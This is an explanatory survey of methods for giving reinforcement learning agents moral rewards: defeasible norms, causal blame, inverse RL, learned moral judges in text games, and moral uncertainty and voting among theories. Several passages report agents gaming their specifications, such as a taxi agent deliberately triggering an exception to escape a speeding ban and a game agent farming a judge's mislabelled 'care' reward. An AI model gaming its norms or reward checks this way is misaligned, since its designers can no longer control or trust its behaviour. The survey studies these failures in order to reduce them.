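The system, called π-NoCCHIO, turns these arguments into a graph of attacks. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then any argument whose attackers have all been defeated, and so on. If there is a parking space nearby, the argument based on that fact defeats the taxi exception, so the ban on stopping applies again. A taxi that stops anyway gets a violation signal of −1. The agent puts avoiding violations strictly ahead of earning the task reward. The thesis recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length, so that the agent gains nothing by postponing one.

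The agent trained for two million steps on a 10 × 10 grid where it had to collect and deliver a passenger. Three norms banned driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. In the basic version, it scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking any norm. In a version where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, it reached the maximum of 140.5 by waiting until evening to pick the passenger up, which meant the trip counted as late and this overrode the speeding ban.

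In norm avoidance, as the thesis calls it, an agent complies with the norms as written but deliberately brings about an exception. To reduce this, the thesis proposes that the agent also learn how likely each action is to defeat a norm. If the agent chooses an action more likely to do so than an available alternative, it counts as responsible and is discouraged from using the exception. In six small test cases with no randomness, an agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one, while three versions of the remedy succeeded in four, five and six. The most successful version also requires information about which states achieve the agent's goals.

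A separate algorithm, ARIA, learns exceptions from recorded decisions. Using 200 cases based on the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, it produced an argument graph with 98.4% accuracy on test cases. However, the taxi's norms were written by hand, and the thesis evaluated each part of the pipeline separately, so it didn't show that an agent could learn good behaviour from norms extracted this way. It also leaves open how to adapt the method to deep reinforcement learning, how to rule out norm avoidance, and how to detect agents that create exceptions for one another.

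### Penalising only the harm the agent caused

Responsibility also matters for ordinary penalties. Suppose the medicine robot gets a penalty whenever a resident wakes up. If a nurse's alarm wakes a resident while the robot is passing, the robot is penalised for something it didn't do. It might learn to avoid residents who need help, or to interfere with the alarm.

In *Moral Reinforcement Learning Using Actual Causation*, Herlau (2022) proposes that an agent learn under the constraint that it must not cause harm. The method draws on theories of actual causation, which give criteria for whether a particular act brought about a particular outcome. A simple test is whether the outcome would still have happened if the agent had acted differently, though the full theories also handle cases with several sufficient causes. The agent receives blame only if its own action caused the harm. In Herlau's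 toy dilemma, a natural choice of reward led to clearly undesirable behaviour, but the agent with the causal constraint learned to avoid causing harm.

The verdicts of this approach depend on its model of what causes what. The designer has to decide whether a failure to help can count as a cause, for example when the robot sees a resident about to fall and does nothing. A constraint that covers only active harm would let the robot carry on with its delivery.

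### What the norms have to supply

Writing norms down makes the reward easier to inspect and change, but the designer has to do more than list prohibitions. In the Pac-Man tests, the norms didn't fully define benevolence and stated only that eating a person isn't benevolent, so the supervisor didn't treat any other kind of cruelty as a violation. The penalty is 0 whenever the prover cannot derive a ban, so anything the norms fail to cover is in effect permitted.

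An unresolved contradiction can have the same result. If one defeasible rule requires an action, another forbids it, and neither has priority, the prover derives neither conclusion and the agent gets no penalty either way. π-NoCCHIO also treats a norm as not applying if the stakeholders' arguments remain undecided. A cautious designer would have to add a rule for such cases, but that rule might forbid everything the agent could do.

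The agent also has to be able to observe the distinctions in the norms. In the larger Pac-Man maze, the designers permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The prover applied the permission correctly, but the weighted-sum agent hardly ate either ghost, because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After the designers gave it separate inputs for the two ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Colour is easy to add to a game's inputs, but a household robot would need some way of telling whether a resident had really invited it in.

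## Learning the moral reward from human behaviour and judgement

Nobody can write a norm for every situation, but people usually manage without one. So a designer can try to infer the moral reward from what people do, or train a model on their moral judgements and use that model to supply the reward.

### Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method that taught the Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts, looks for a reward function that makes an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Ng and Russell that gives the exact condition. A reward R fits an observed policy π if and only if, for every action a,

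(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the return from each state. Under this condition, switching to another action for one step would not raise the return in any state. The condition is a set of linear inequalities that infinitely many rewards can satisfy.

Suppose a nurse carries the medicine and takes the six-step corridor rather than the two-step route through the private room. If she gets a reward of g for a delivery and a penalty of p for an intrusion, the corridor is at least as good when 0.59g ≥ 0.9g − p, or p ≥ 0.31g. With g at 10, a penalty of 4 fits her behaviour as well as a penalty of 4,000. A reward with no penalty also fits if she enjoys the view from the corridor enough. So does a reward of 0 for everything, because it makes every policy equally good.

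Amin and Singh show that some of this ambiguity is permanent. No amount of observation can rule out the zero reward, and in environments that never end, rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged. Observing the same person in several environments can reduce the rest. If the nurse still takes the corridor when it is 20 steps long, p must be at least 7.65, and if she cuts through the room, p is at most 7.65. If the person always acts optimally and the observer can design the environments freely, a few environments are enough. But if the nurse regards the room as absolutely off limits, her choices will never reveal an upper bound on p.

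With only one environment, the observer needs another way to choose a reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which Ng and Russell set out the problem, suggests picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the nurse's own reward. Asking people to compare courses of action provides different evidence, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both these comparisons and observed behaviour. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that comparisons also leave some ambiguity.

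The inference also depends on a model of how people's behaviour follows from their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms assume something close to optimal behaviour, although people are often averse to risk and discount the future in ways that the standard formula doesn't capture. A small error in the model can change the inference a lot. If the observer assumes that the nurse's discount factor is 0.9 but it is actually 0.99, her taking the corridor shows only that p is at least 0.39, not 3.10. If she once enters the room by mistake, an observer who treats all her acts as optimal will conclude that she doesn't much mind entering.

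Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* objects on more practical grounds that inverse reinforcement learning hides norms inside the learned reward, where nobody can read them. It describes an alternative that infers explicit norms from behaviour and writes them in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions on whole histories.

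### Penalising departures from ordinary behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning needs recordings of people doing the agent's own task, and doing it well. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to use cheaper data, such as recordings of people jogging, shopping or wandering about. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal. The designer writes only the task reward, and the method adds a second reward, H, that depends on how the agent's behaviour differs from people's:

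| Condition | H(s, a) |
|---|---|
| The agent is more likely than people to take action a, and people take it with a probability below τₙ | −cₙD |
| The agent is less likely than people to take action a, and people take it with a probability above τₚ | +cₚD |
| Anything else | 0 |

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the agent and people behave alike in that state. The designer sets the thresholds τₙ (close to zero) and τₚ (high), and the weights cₙ and cₚ.

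Wu and Lin tried the method in three small simulations, averaging over 150 to 1,000 runs:

| Test | Task reward | Moral behaviour to learn | Effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk across a 10 × 10 room with 16 babies, five of them crying | 20 for the milk, −1 for other steps | Go round quiet babies and comfort crying ones | Better on both counts |
| Drive in traffic with injured cats on the road | −20 for a collision, 0.5 for driving straight | Avoid the cats | Far fewer cats hit, with no significant change in collisions |
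| Drive in traffic where elderly people with dementia are trapped | As above | Pick them up | More rescues, with a slightly lower task reward |

In the first test, the agent comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from, because it planned its route while they only reacted to babies next to them. These people walked at random and followed rules the researchers had written, such as comforting a neighbouring crying baby 95% of the time. The tests therefore show that the method can recover rules from behaviour that follows them, but not that recordings of real people contain such rules. Wu and Lin also report the best results over several settings of cₙ and cₚ, so somebody still had to choose the size of the penalty.

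The size of the penalty is hard to control because D shrinks as the agent improves. For example, if people cross the private room with a probability of 0.3% and cₙ is 2, a robot that is equally likely to cross or not gets a penalty of about 4.5 for crossing, which is above the threshold of 3.10. Once its probability of crossing has fallen to 10%, the penalty is only about 0.5, so crossing again earns the robot more reward than not crossing.

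### Common behaviour and permissible behaviour

The more basic objection is that what people commonly do is not the same as what is permissible. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, a car trained this way can earn a bonus for speeding and a penalty for driving at the legal speed. A robot that takes an acceptable route through a laundry is penalised if nobody else uses that route. The method would also discourage heroic acts, which are rare almost by definition.

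Wu and Lin's formula makes this worse by exaggerating majorities. It turns counts of what people did into probabilities, using a confidence setting of 0.95, and each extra observation of an action multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If 51 people took the corridor and 49 crossed the private room, the odds against crossing are 19² = 361 to 1, which gives the 0.3% in the example above even though almost half the people crossed. The formula comes from work on human feedback, where each count is a vote on which single action is right. It suits permissibility poorly because several actions can be permissible at once.

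### Rewards taken from professional models

Another option is to copy neither people's behaviour nor a programmer's intuitions, but to use the mathematical models that professionals already rely on. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, compared rewards of this kind with hand-written ones for a drone on a 20 × 20 grid. They had no human participants apart from one programmer, who wrote and tuned five reward functions for each of three tasks:

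- **Disaster relief.** The drone chooses a route for dropping aid. The modelled reward multiplies predictions of deaths, people affected and damage costs.
- **Wildlife.** The drone crosses a game reserve. The modelled reward uses equations for predator and prey populations to penalise disturbance.
- **Cardiac arrest.** The drone delivers a defibrillator. The modelled reward is based on the expected survival rate, 0.549t^(−0.584), where t is the time to defibrillation in minutes.

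The three tasks, with five grids per task and six reward functions per grid, made 90 experiments. In the disaster task, the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average hand-written one on four of the five grids, but the best hand-written reward sometimes did better. In the wildlife task, the modelled reward caused no disturbance on any grid, while the hand-written rewards often caused some. In the defibrillator task, it only equalled the best hand-written reward, and a plain penalty of 1 per step was enough.

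The comparison favours the models in two ways. Rigley and colleagues measured success largely by the quantities the modelled rewards were built to improve, such as predicted damage and expected survival. They also compared the model with the average of the programmer's five attempts, whereas a real designer would use the best one. The variation between those attempts still shows how much an agent's moral behaviour can depend on one person's guesses.

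A model of this kind can predict how many people will survive, but somebody has to choose survival as the goal. Such choices are easy to miss. In the disaster reward, predicted damage costs rise with an area's GDP, so if the predicted numbers of deaths and people affected are the same in two areas, the richer area has the greater claim to aid.

### A text model as moral judge

Models of survival or wildlife each cover one domain, but a model trained on moral judgements in ordinary language can be applied much more widely. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "take watch" and reads what happens. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. They marked every morally relevant event as good or bad, noted whether it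 affected the player or others, and rated its severity from 1 to 3. The researchers used these labels to evaluate the agents. The games' own scoring is a bad moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert playthroughs are immoral. One game, for example, gives 3 points for squeezing a lizard to death.

The judge was RoBERTa-large, a language model that the researchers had trained further on everyday moral judgements. It received only the command, in the form "I take watch.", and returned a score f for how immoral this was. The agent, a Q-learner, then chose between commands using adjusted values:

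Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k if f(a) > τ, and Q(c, a) otherwise

where c is the game text so far, τ is a threshold and k is 10, large enough to act as a ban. This is called policy shaping, because it alters the agent's choices and leaves the reward alone. For comparison, the researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act, and replaced the judge with the students' own labels:

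| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral adjustment | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Judge, reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Judge, adjusted values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels, reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels, adjusted values | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality is the summed severity of bad acts towards others. With the judge and adjusted values, it fell by 39%, while progress barely fell. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own figures. The agent also behaved better throughout training, so it did less harm while exploring. The last two rows for the students' labels show that setting the penalty is still a problem even with a perfect judge, since a penalty of 0.5 was often too small to outweigh the points.

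However, all these agents played poorly, completing less than 4% of a game, while the experts, who finished, committed far more immoral acts in total. Behaving well could hold back an agent much more if it were able to reach the parts of a game that require theft or violence. The judge was also weak, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard test of moral questions, and because it received only the command, it couldn't distinguish taking one's own watch from taking somebody else's.

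### Better judges and separate moral scores

Later work improved both the judge and the way agents use it. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. They trained the component that suggests commands to learn less from examples that Delphi rated as bad, so that it rarely offered the agent bad commands, instead of penalising the agent for choosing them. Compared with a re-run of the 2021 method, harm fell from 1.48 to 1.26 and completion rose from 3.39% to 3.76%. When they also used a smaller judge to reduce the reward for bad commands, completion dropped to 2.45% and harm rose to 1.53.

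A single score for immorality doesn't distinguish between lying and killing. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, therefore trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games. They left the trained agent as it was and mixed its choice probabilities with the classifier's:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_agent(a) + αP_classifier(a)

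They ran it on ten games, setting the violations of a player who chooses at random to 100:

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on points only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Penalised during training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random player | 11.98 | 100 |

Mixing lets a user change α or the choice of violation without retraining. With α at 1 and killing as the only target, mixing cut killings from 162 to 50. But the older penalty reduced violations overall by nearly as much, and its agents kept most of their points. In the separate scores for each violation, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer deception as the milder alternative to violence.

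Other researchers took their categories from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, first looked for a model that could score all five. One model never labelled killing a troll as immoral, and adding a full stop could reverse its output. Another scored individual words, so it labelled "Killing is bad" as immoral. Lubbers and fellow students instead scored one game by hand. Agents with extreme weights on these scores mostly got stuck repeating the same actions.

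In *Patronus*, Sagar used a language model to assign the five moral foundation scores and weighted them using surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. Across five games, the agent with equal weights completed 6.29%, compared with 6.55% for an agent without moral scores. It committed about a third as many bad acts per percent of the game completed. The differences between the political profiles were less clear because 63.5% of all labels were for harm and several other foundations hardly appeared.

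### Disagreement and bias in the labels

The great advantage of a learned judge is that it can assess actions nobody has labelled. *Zork I*, one of the 25 games, allows about 10¹⁴ different commands at each step, too many for a designer to classify. But the judge learns from people, who don't always agree. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 scenes from the games to crowdworkers, who agreed with the students' labels of good or bad only 67% of the time, and with the full label, including severity, only 24% of the time. Agreement among the workers was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

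Training on the majority's answer hides such disagreements. Mujtaba and colleagues discarded training examples on which the annotators reached no consensus, which gives cleaner data but leaves the classifier without examples of the most disputed cases. The majority's answer also depends on who the annotators are. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards Western norms, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training mainly on English text can skew newer models in the same direction.

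Language models have become much better judges of moral questions since 2021. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they reproduce people's aggregate answers to classic dilemmas, though they tend to be more rigid than people and sensitive to wording. It also warns that models that score well as judges can still act destructively as agents. *ABHBench* (2026) therefore tests models by having them play a story game with no stated moral rules instead of asking them for verdicts.

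### When the agent searches for the judge's mistakes

A low error rate is less reassuring when an agent trains against the judge. Suppose the medicine robot's judge wrongly passes 1% of intrusions, and there are 200 ways to cross the private room, differing in time, door or speed. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge passes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. That crossing returns 9.0, while the corridor returns 5.90, so a robot that explores enough will find the crossing and use it on every trip. The judge would then be wrong about every intrusion the robot commits, even though its error rate across all possible intrusions is still only 1%.

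A judge tends to give similar acts similar scores, so real errors are correlated. This leaves fewer separate gaps, but each gap covers more acts. Real error rates can also be higher than 1%. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifier for killing missed about 6% of cases, and at that rate 50 independent chances would be enough for a 95% probability of a gap. They added the classifiers after the agents had finished training, so the agents could not learn where the gaps were.

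A stricter classifier would miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, which are already common because violations are rare. The trespassing classifier was 93.5% accurate and caught 97% of trespasses, but its published scores imply that about 13 of every 14 acts it flagged were innocent. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms a minor risk in games because they make the agent more cautious. In a hospital, the same caution could keep an agent from delivering medicine.

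In Sagar's experiments, an agent collected reward from a judge's mistake. Of 150 labels checked, 19.3% were entirely wrong, even though the judge model had answered very consistently when it labelled the games three times. The game *Enchanter* stops players from walking into danger and prints a warning. The model labelled this warning as an act of care by the player, so an agent could earn moral credit by repeatedly trying to walk into danger. The agent with the moderate profile exploited this most. Its care score averaged 2.65 over the five games, but only 0.0025 when *Enchanter* was left out.

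## Acting when the right moral reward is unknown

An agent trained on one judge's verdicts acts as if they were all correct, even where the people who supplied the labels disagreed. To make the agent allow for doubt, a designer can treat the true moral reward as something the agent doesn't know but can ask about. Alternatively, the designer can divide the agent's belief among several moral theories and have it look for a compromise.

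### Asking what is right

In a 2016 proposal by Abel and colleagues, the agent learns what is right by asking people. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state and uses observations to form a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. The correct moral reward function is part of the hidden state, so people's answers and demonstrations are evidence about it.

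The first example, "Cake or Death", comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who always knows the answer. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. Asking earns 0, as does making the wrong choice.

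| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best policy is to ask. Armstrong used the example to show how a different design fails, one in which the agent averages the possible reward functions according to its present beliefs and judges the future by that average. Killing is then worth 1.5 and baking 0.5. If the agent asks, it expects to bake half the time and kill half the time, so asking is worth only 1, and it kills without asking. In Abel and colleagues' version, the reward function stays the same and only the agent's belief about it changes, so the agent gains nothing by remaining ignorant.

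But the sensible result depends on the agent losing no reward by asking and getting a reliable answer. Killing wrongly carries no penalty, so an agent that couldn't ask would kill whenever it put the chance that killing is ethical above 25%. At even odds, the agent would kill without asking if asking reduced its reward by more than 0.5, and it would kill whatever the answer was if the companion were right less than 75% of the time.

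### The burning room

In the second example, "Burning Room", a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with a probability of 0.7. The long route avoids the fire, but the object burns with a probability of 0.05 before the robot gets there. The rewards are:

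- 10 for delivering the object by the short route, or 6 by the long one
- −10 if the object burns
- −20 if the robot burns and the owner preferred the robot, or −5 if the owner preferred the object
- −0.5 for asking

Abel and colleagues give these values for the case with a fire:

| Policy | Owner prefers the robot | Owner prefers the object |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
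| Ask, then take the better route | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ |

They conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. Their figures don't support this for a robot that considers the owner equally likely to prefer the object or not. Even without discounting (γ = 1), asking is worth 6.0 if the owner prefers the object and 5.2 if not. The average is 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route straight away. If q is the probability that the owner prefers the object, asking is worth 5.2 + 0.8q and the short route is worth 17.5q − 11, so asking is best only if q is between about 0.63 and 0.97.

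The values also don't follow from any single reading of the reward function. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for a burnt object. With the penalty, the long route is worth 5.2. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, so the robot delivers the object only if it survives. But the 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, so here the object arrives even if the robot burns. Choosing one reading and keeping to it changes what the robot should do:

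| Reading | Short route, owner prefers robot | Short route, owner prefers object | Long route | Best at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −11 | 6.5 | 5.7 | Long route |
| No delivery if the robot burns | −11 | −0.5 | 5.2 | Long route |
| Delivery even if the robot burns | −4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | Ask |

On the second reading, asking is never worthwhile, because the long route is better whatever the owner prefers. On the third, asking is worth 5.35 at even odds. Even in this world of five yes-or-no facts and three actions, whether the robot should consult its owner depends on a detail unrelated to ethics.

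In a realistic case, the designer would also have to supply a list of possible moral reward functions, a starting belief about which is right, and a model of how people's answers depend on the truth. If the right reward function isn't on the list, no answer can lead the agent to it. Abel and colleagues suggest using inverse reinforcement learning for part of this, but that method has its own ambiguities. They also note that finding the best policy is intractable for tasks of limited length and impossible in general for endless ones.

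The agent's designers see it as an advantage that it avoids harmful ways of learning. It would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. However, this holds only if the agent already assigns a high enough probability to the experiments carrying a large penalty.

### Whether killing is right in one of the states

Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate moral reward function, but they point out that killing three people has the highest moral reward in one state of "Cake or Death", which by their standard makes it the right thing to do there. They compare this to an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide. They also consider it incidental that the agent's policy is moral, because the policy maximises expected reward, while rightness depends on the actual moral reward.

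A defender can reply that the state is only a possibility the agent entertains, a reading that Knoks and Slavkovik themselves mention. A doctor who doesn't know whether a drug is safe has to plan for the possibility that it is, which doesn't imply that it is. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, examines the view that people should treat uncertainty about basic moral questions much like uncertainty about ordinary facts. On this view, a state where killing is ethical is the same kind of thing as a state where the room is not on fire. On the second objection, asking earns the highest possible reward in both states of "Cake or Death", so asking is a morally best policy in that example whichever state is real. This isn't true in general. If a robot takes the long route because it is unsure, and its owner in fact preferred the object, the robot gets less reward than it could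 have.

The defence justifies the method but not the agent's 50% belief that killing is ethical. A designer who is certain that killing is wrong should set that probability to 0, and then no answer from a companion could persuade the agent to kill.

Sepielli discusses the worry that it may be impossible to compare values across moral theories. "Cake or Death" relies on such a comparison, since its rewards of 1 and 3 come from two different moral views. If the reward for killing were 0.3 instead of 3, an agent that couldn't ask would bake, although each view would still favour the same act.

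### Why rival theories have no common scale

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, try to avoid comparing rewards across moral theories. They give each theory a credence, which is the probability that it is right, and its own reward function, which they call a choiceworthiness function. If all the theories used the same scale, the agent could choose the action with the highest total reward, weighted by credence. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

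The trolley problem illustrates the difficulty. A runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it towards one person. Ecoffet and Lehman's utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so it gives −1 for switching and −5 for doing nothing. Their deontology counts only harm that the agent causes, so it gives −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. With equal credence in both theories, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent switches. If the deontological rewards are ten times larger, switching scores −5.5, so the agent does nothing. The credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 20% to 71%.

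Both versions of deontology give the same preferences, even between gambles, so nothing in the theory determines which version is right. With an ordinary penalty, the designer can at least ask people how much risk they would accept. But here the utilitarian number counts people, while the deontological one measures something like the agent's responsibility for the harm, so it isn't clear what to ask people to find the exchange rate between them.

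If a machine weights each theory's values by its credence in that theory and adds them up, a theory that uses very large numbers can determine the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two burning rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Utilitarianism gives −1 for going left and −2 for going right, while a theory with a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger gives −10,000 and −1,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, the weighted sums are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. Szabo and colleagues prove that under this rule, theories can dominate the decision however small their combined credence is.

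They propose replacing the weighted average with a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme scores, or with a weighted median. Under either one, the robot goes left. But once one theory has more than half the credence, it alone determines the median, no matter how much is at stake. Both methods also assume that the theories already share a scale, so they limit the damage from extreme scores but don't determine what the scores should be.

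### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman start instead from a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Their first method, Nash voting, trains a separate program for each theory to compete for control of the agent:

1. Each program starts the episode with the same budget of votes.
2. At every step, it casts votes of any size for or against each available action.
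3. The method multiplies the votes by the theory's credence, adds them up, and carries out the action with the highest total.
4. It deducts the size of each program's votes from its budget. If a program overspends, the method scales its votes down to what was left.

Each program learns to vote in whatever way gets the most reward under its own theory. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no program could do better by changing only its own voting.

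Rescaling a theory's rewards makes no difference here, because the voting budgets are equal. But when there is only one decision, each program uses all its votes on the action its theory ranks highest, so the theory with more credence always determines what the agent does. With 51% credence in deontology, the agent does nothing whether there are two people on the track or ten. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode, the number of people had some effect on the agent's choice, because each program could now gain by saving votes for a more important decision.

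Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In a version with three options, the agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing is the best option under utilitarianism and the worst under deontology, while diverting is tolerable under both. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent always either pushed the man or did nothing.

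### Variance voting

The second method takes away the opportunity for tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its actual preferences. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, devote a chapter to the idea, and Ecoffet and Lehman adapt it to sequences of decisions. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total choice-worthiness, under that theory, of taking action a in state s. The average of Qᵢ over the available actions is μᵢ(s). The divisor σᵢ measures how much Qᵢ typically varies between actions. The method computes it from the variance across actions, averaged over all the states the agent encounters. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the votes stay the same.

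The experiments varied the number of people on the main track between 1 and 10. Treating the three-option dilemma as a single decision, with five people on the track and equal credences, gives these votes:

| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.73 | −1.37 | −0.32 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
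| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

The compromise wins, as it did in the experiment when the credences were fairly close.

Variance voting also takes account of the stakes, because σᵢ is an average over dilemmas of different sizes. By the same simplified calculation for the ordinary trolley problem, the agent switches to save five people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 57%, and to save ten if it is above 37%. But if training had included up to 100 people, saving five would require a credence of about 93%. Whoever chooses the training dilemmas therefore unintentionally sets an exchange rate between the theories, even though the method doesn't require anyone to specify one. Once the σᵢ values settle, the method is equivalent to an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ.

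This dependence caused the method's clearest failure. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harms a great many people, with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory favours it and the agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched. The extra option increases the spread of the utilitarian values far more than the spread of the deontological values, so the utilitarian votes on the other two options shrink more than the deontological votes do. Removing options that every theory rejects would help in this example, but the problem would return if a third theory favoured doomsday, even if the agent gave that theory very little credence.

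In a further experiment, a guard stood beside the large man, so the agent had to lie before it could push the man. Lying and then not pushing is pointless under utilitarianism and wrong under deontology, but with ordinary Q-learning the agent often did this. The utilitarian estimate was calculated as if utilitarianism would also decide the next step, so utilitarianism voted strongly for lying and then lost the vote on pushing. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by updating each theory's estimate with the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the action that theory ranks highest.

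| Experiment | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley problem | Ignores the number of people | Takes the number into account |
| Three options | No compromise | Compromises when credences are close |
| Doomsday option | Unaffected | Does nothing more often |
| Lying to the guard | Rarely lies for nothing | Rarely lies for nothing, after the fix |

Some failure of this kind may be unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness that always respects unanimous preferences and is never swayed by irrelevant options must let a single voter decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimity but can be swayed by irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting is not swayed by them but can violate unanimity. Picking a theory at random in proportion to its credence would avoid Arrow's result. But if a theory with 0.1% credence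 favoured doomsday and the agent drew a new theory at each step, the chance of doomsday within 1,000 steps would be 63%.

These results are best read as illustrations because each comes from a single training run in a small grid. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman published the result they judged most representative.

### What later work has changed

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, by Gustafsson, raises a more general objection to methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation. It argues that these methods can recommend a series of choices that every theory rates as worse than the opposite choices. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent should avoid this while its weights stay fixed, because it then behaves as if it had a single reward function. But new training dilemmas would change the weights, and the choices made before and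 after the change might together form such a series.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compares actions under different moral theories without putting the theories on a common numerical scale. In its test case, a diabetic man who has lost his insulin has a 16% chance of surviving until his next delivery. If he steals his neighbour's insulin, his chance rises to 75%, but she has a 25% chance of dying. A utilitarian can turn these figures into expected utilities, whereas a duty not to steal is simply violated or not. Kolker and colleagues therefore evaluate the possible outcomes under each theory in that theory's own terms, then compare them as arguments. One outcome counts against another if the second violates a theory that the first does not, and the action behind the second was also more likely to violate that theory. The agent picks the action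 with the lowest probability of an outcome it would have reason to regret. However, the designer has to rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them credences, and a fixed ranking cannot adapt to the situation.

Szabo and Modgil (2026) propose in *Accounting for Context* that a robot's credences in moral theories may need to depend on the situation. They put the firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade, where it can save either a patient in one room or, in another, a stock of insulin that many others may need. The robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so it should rely less on utilitarianism when judging the insulin room. If its credences are 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology, and the prediction has a reliability of 0.1, its credence in utilitarianism for that room drops to 13%. Its credences for the patient's room stay the same.

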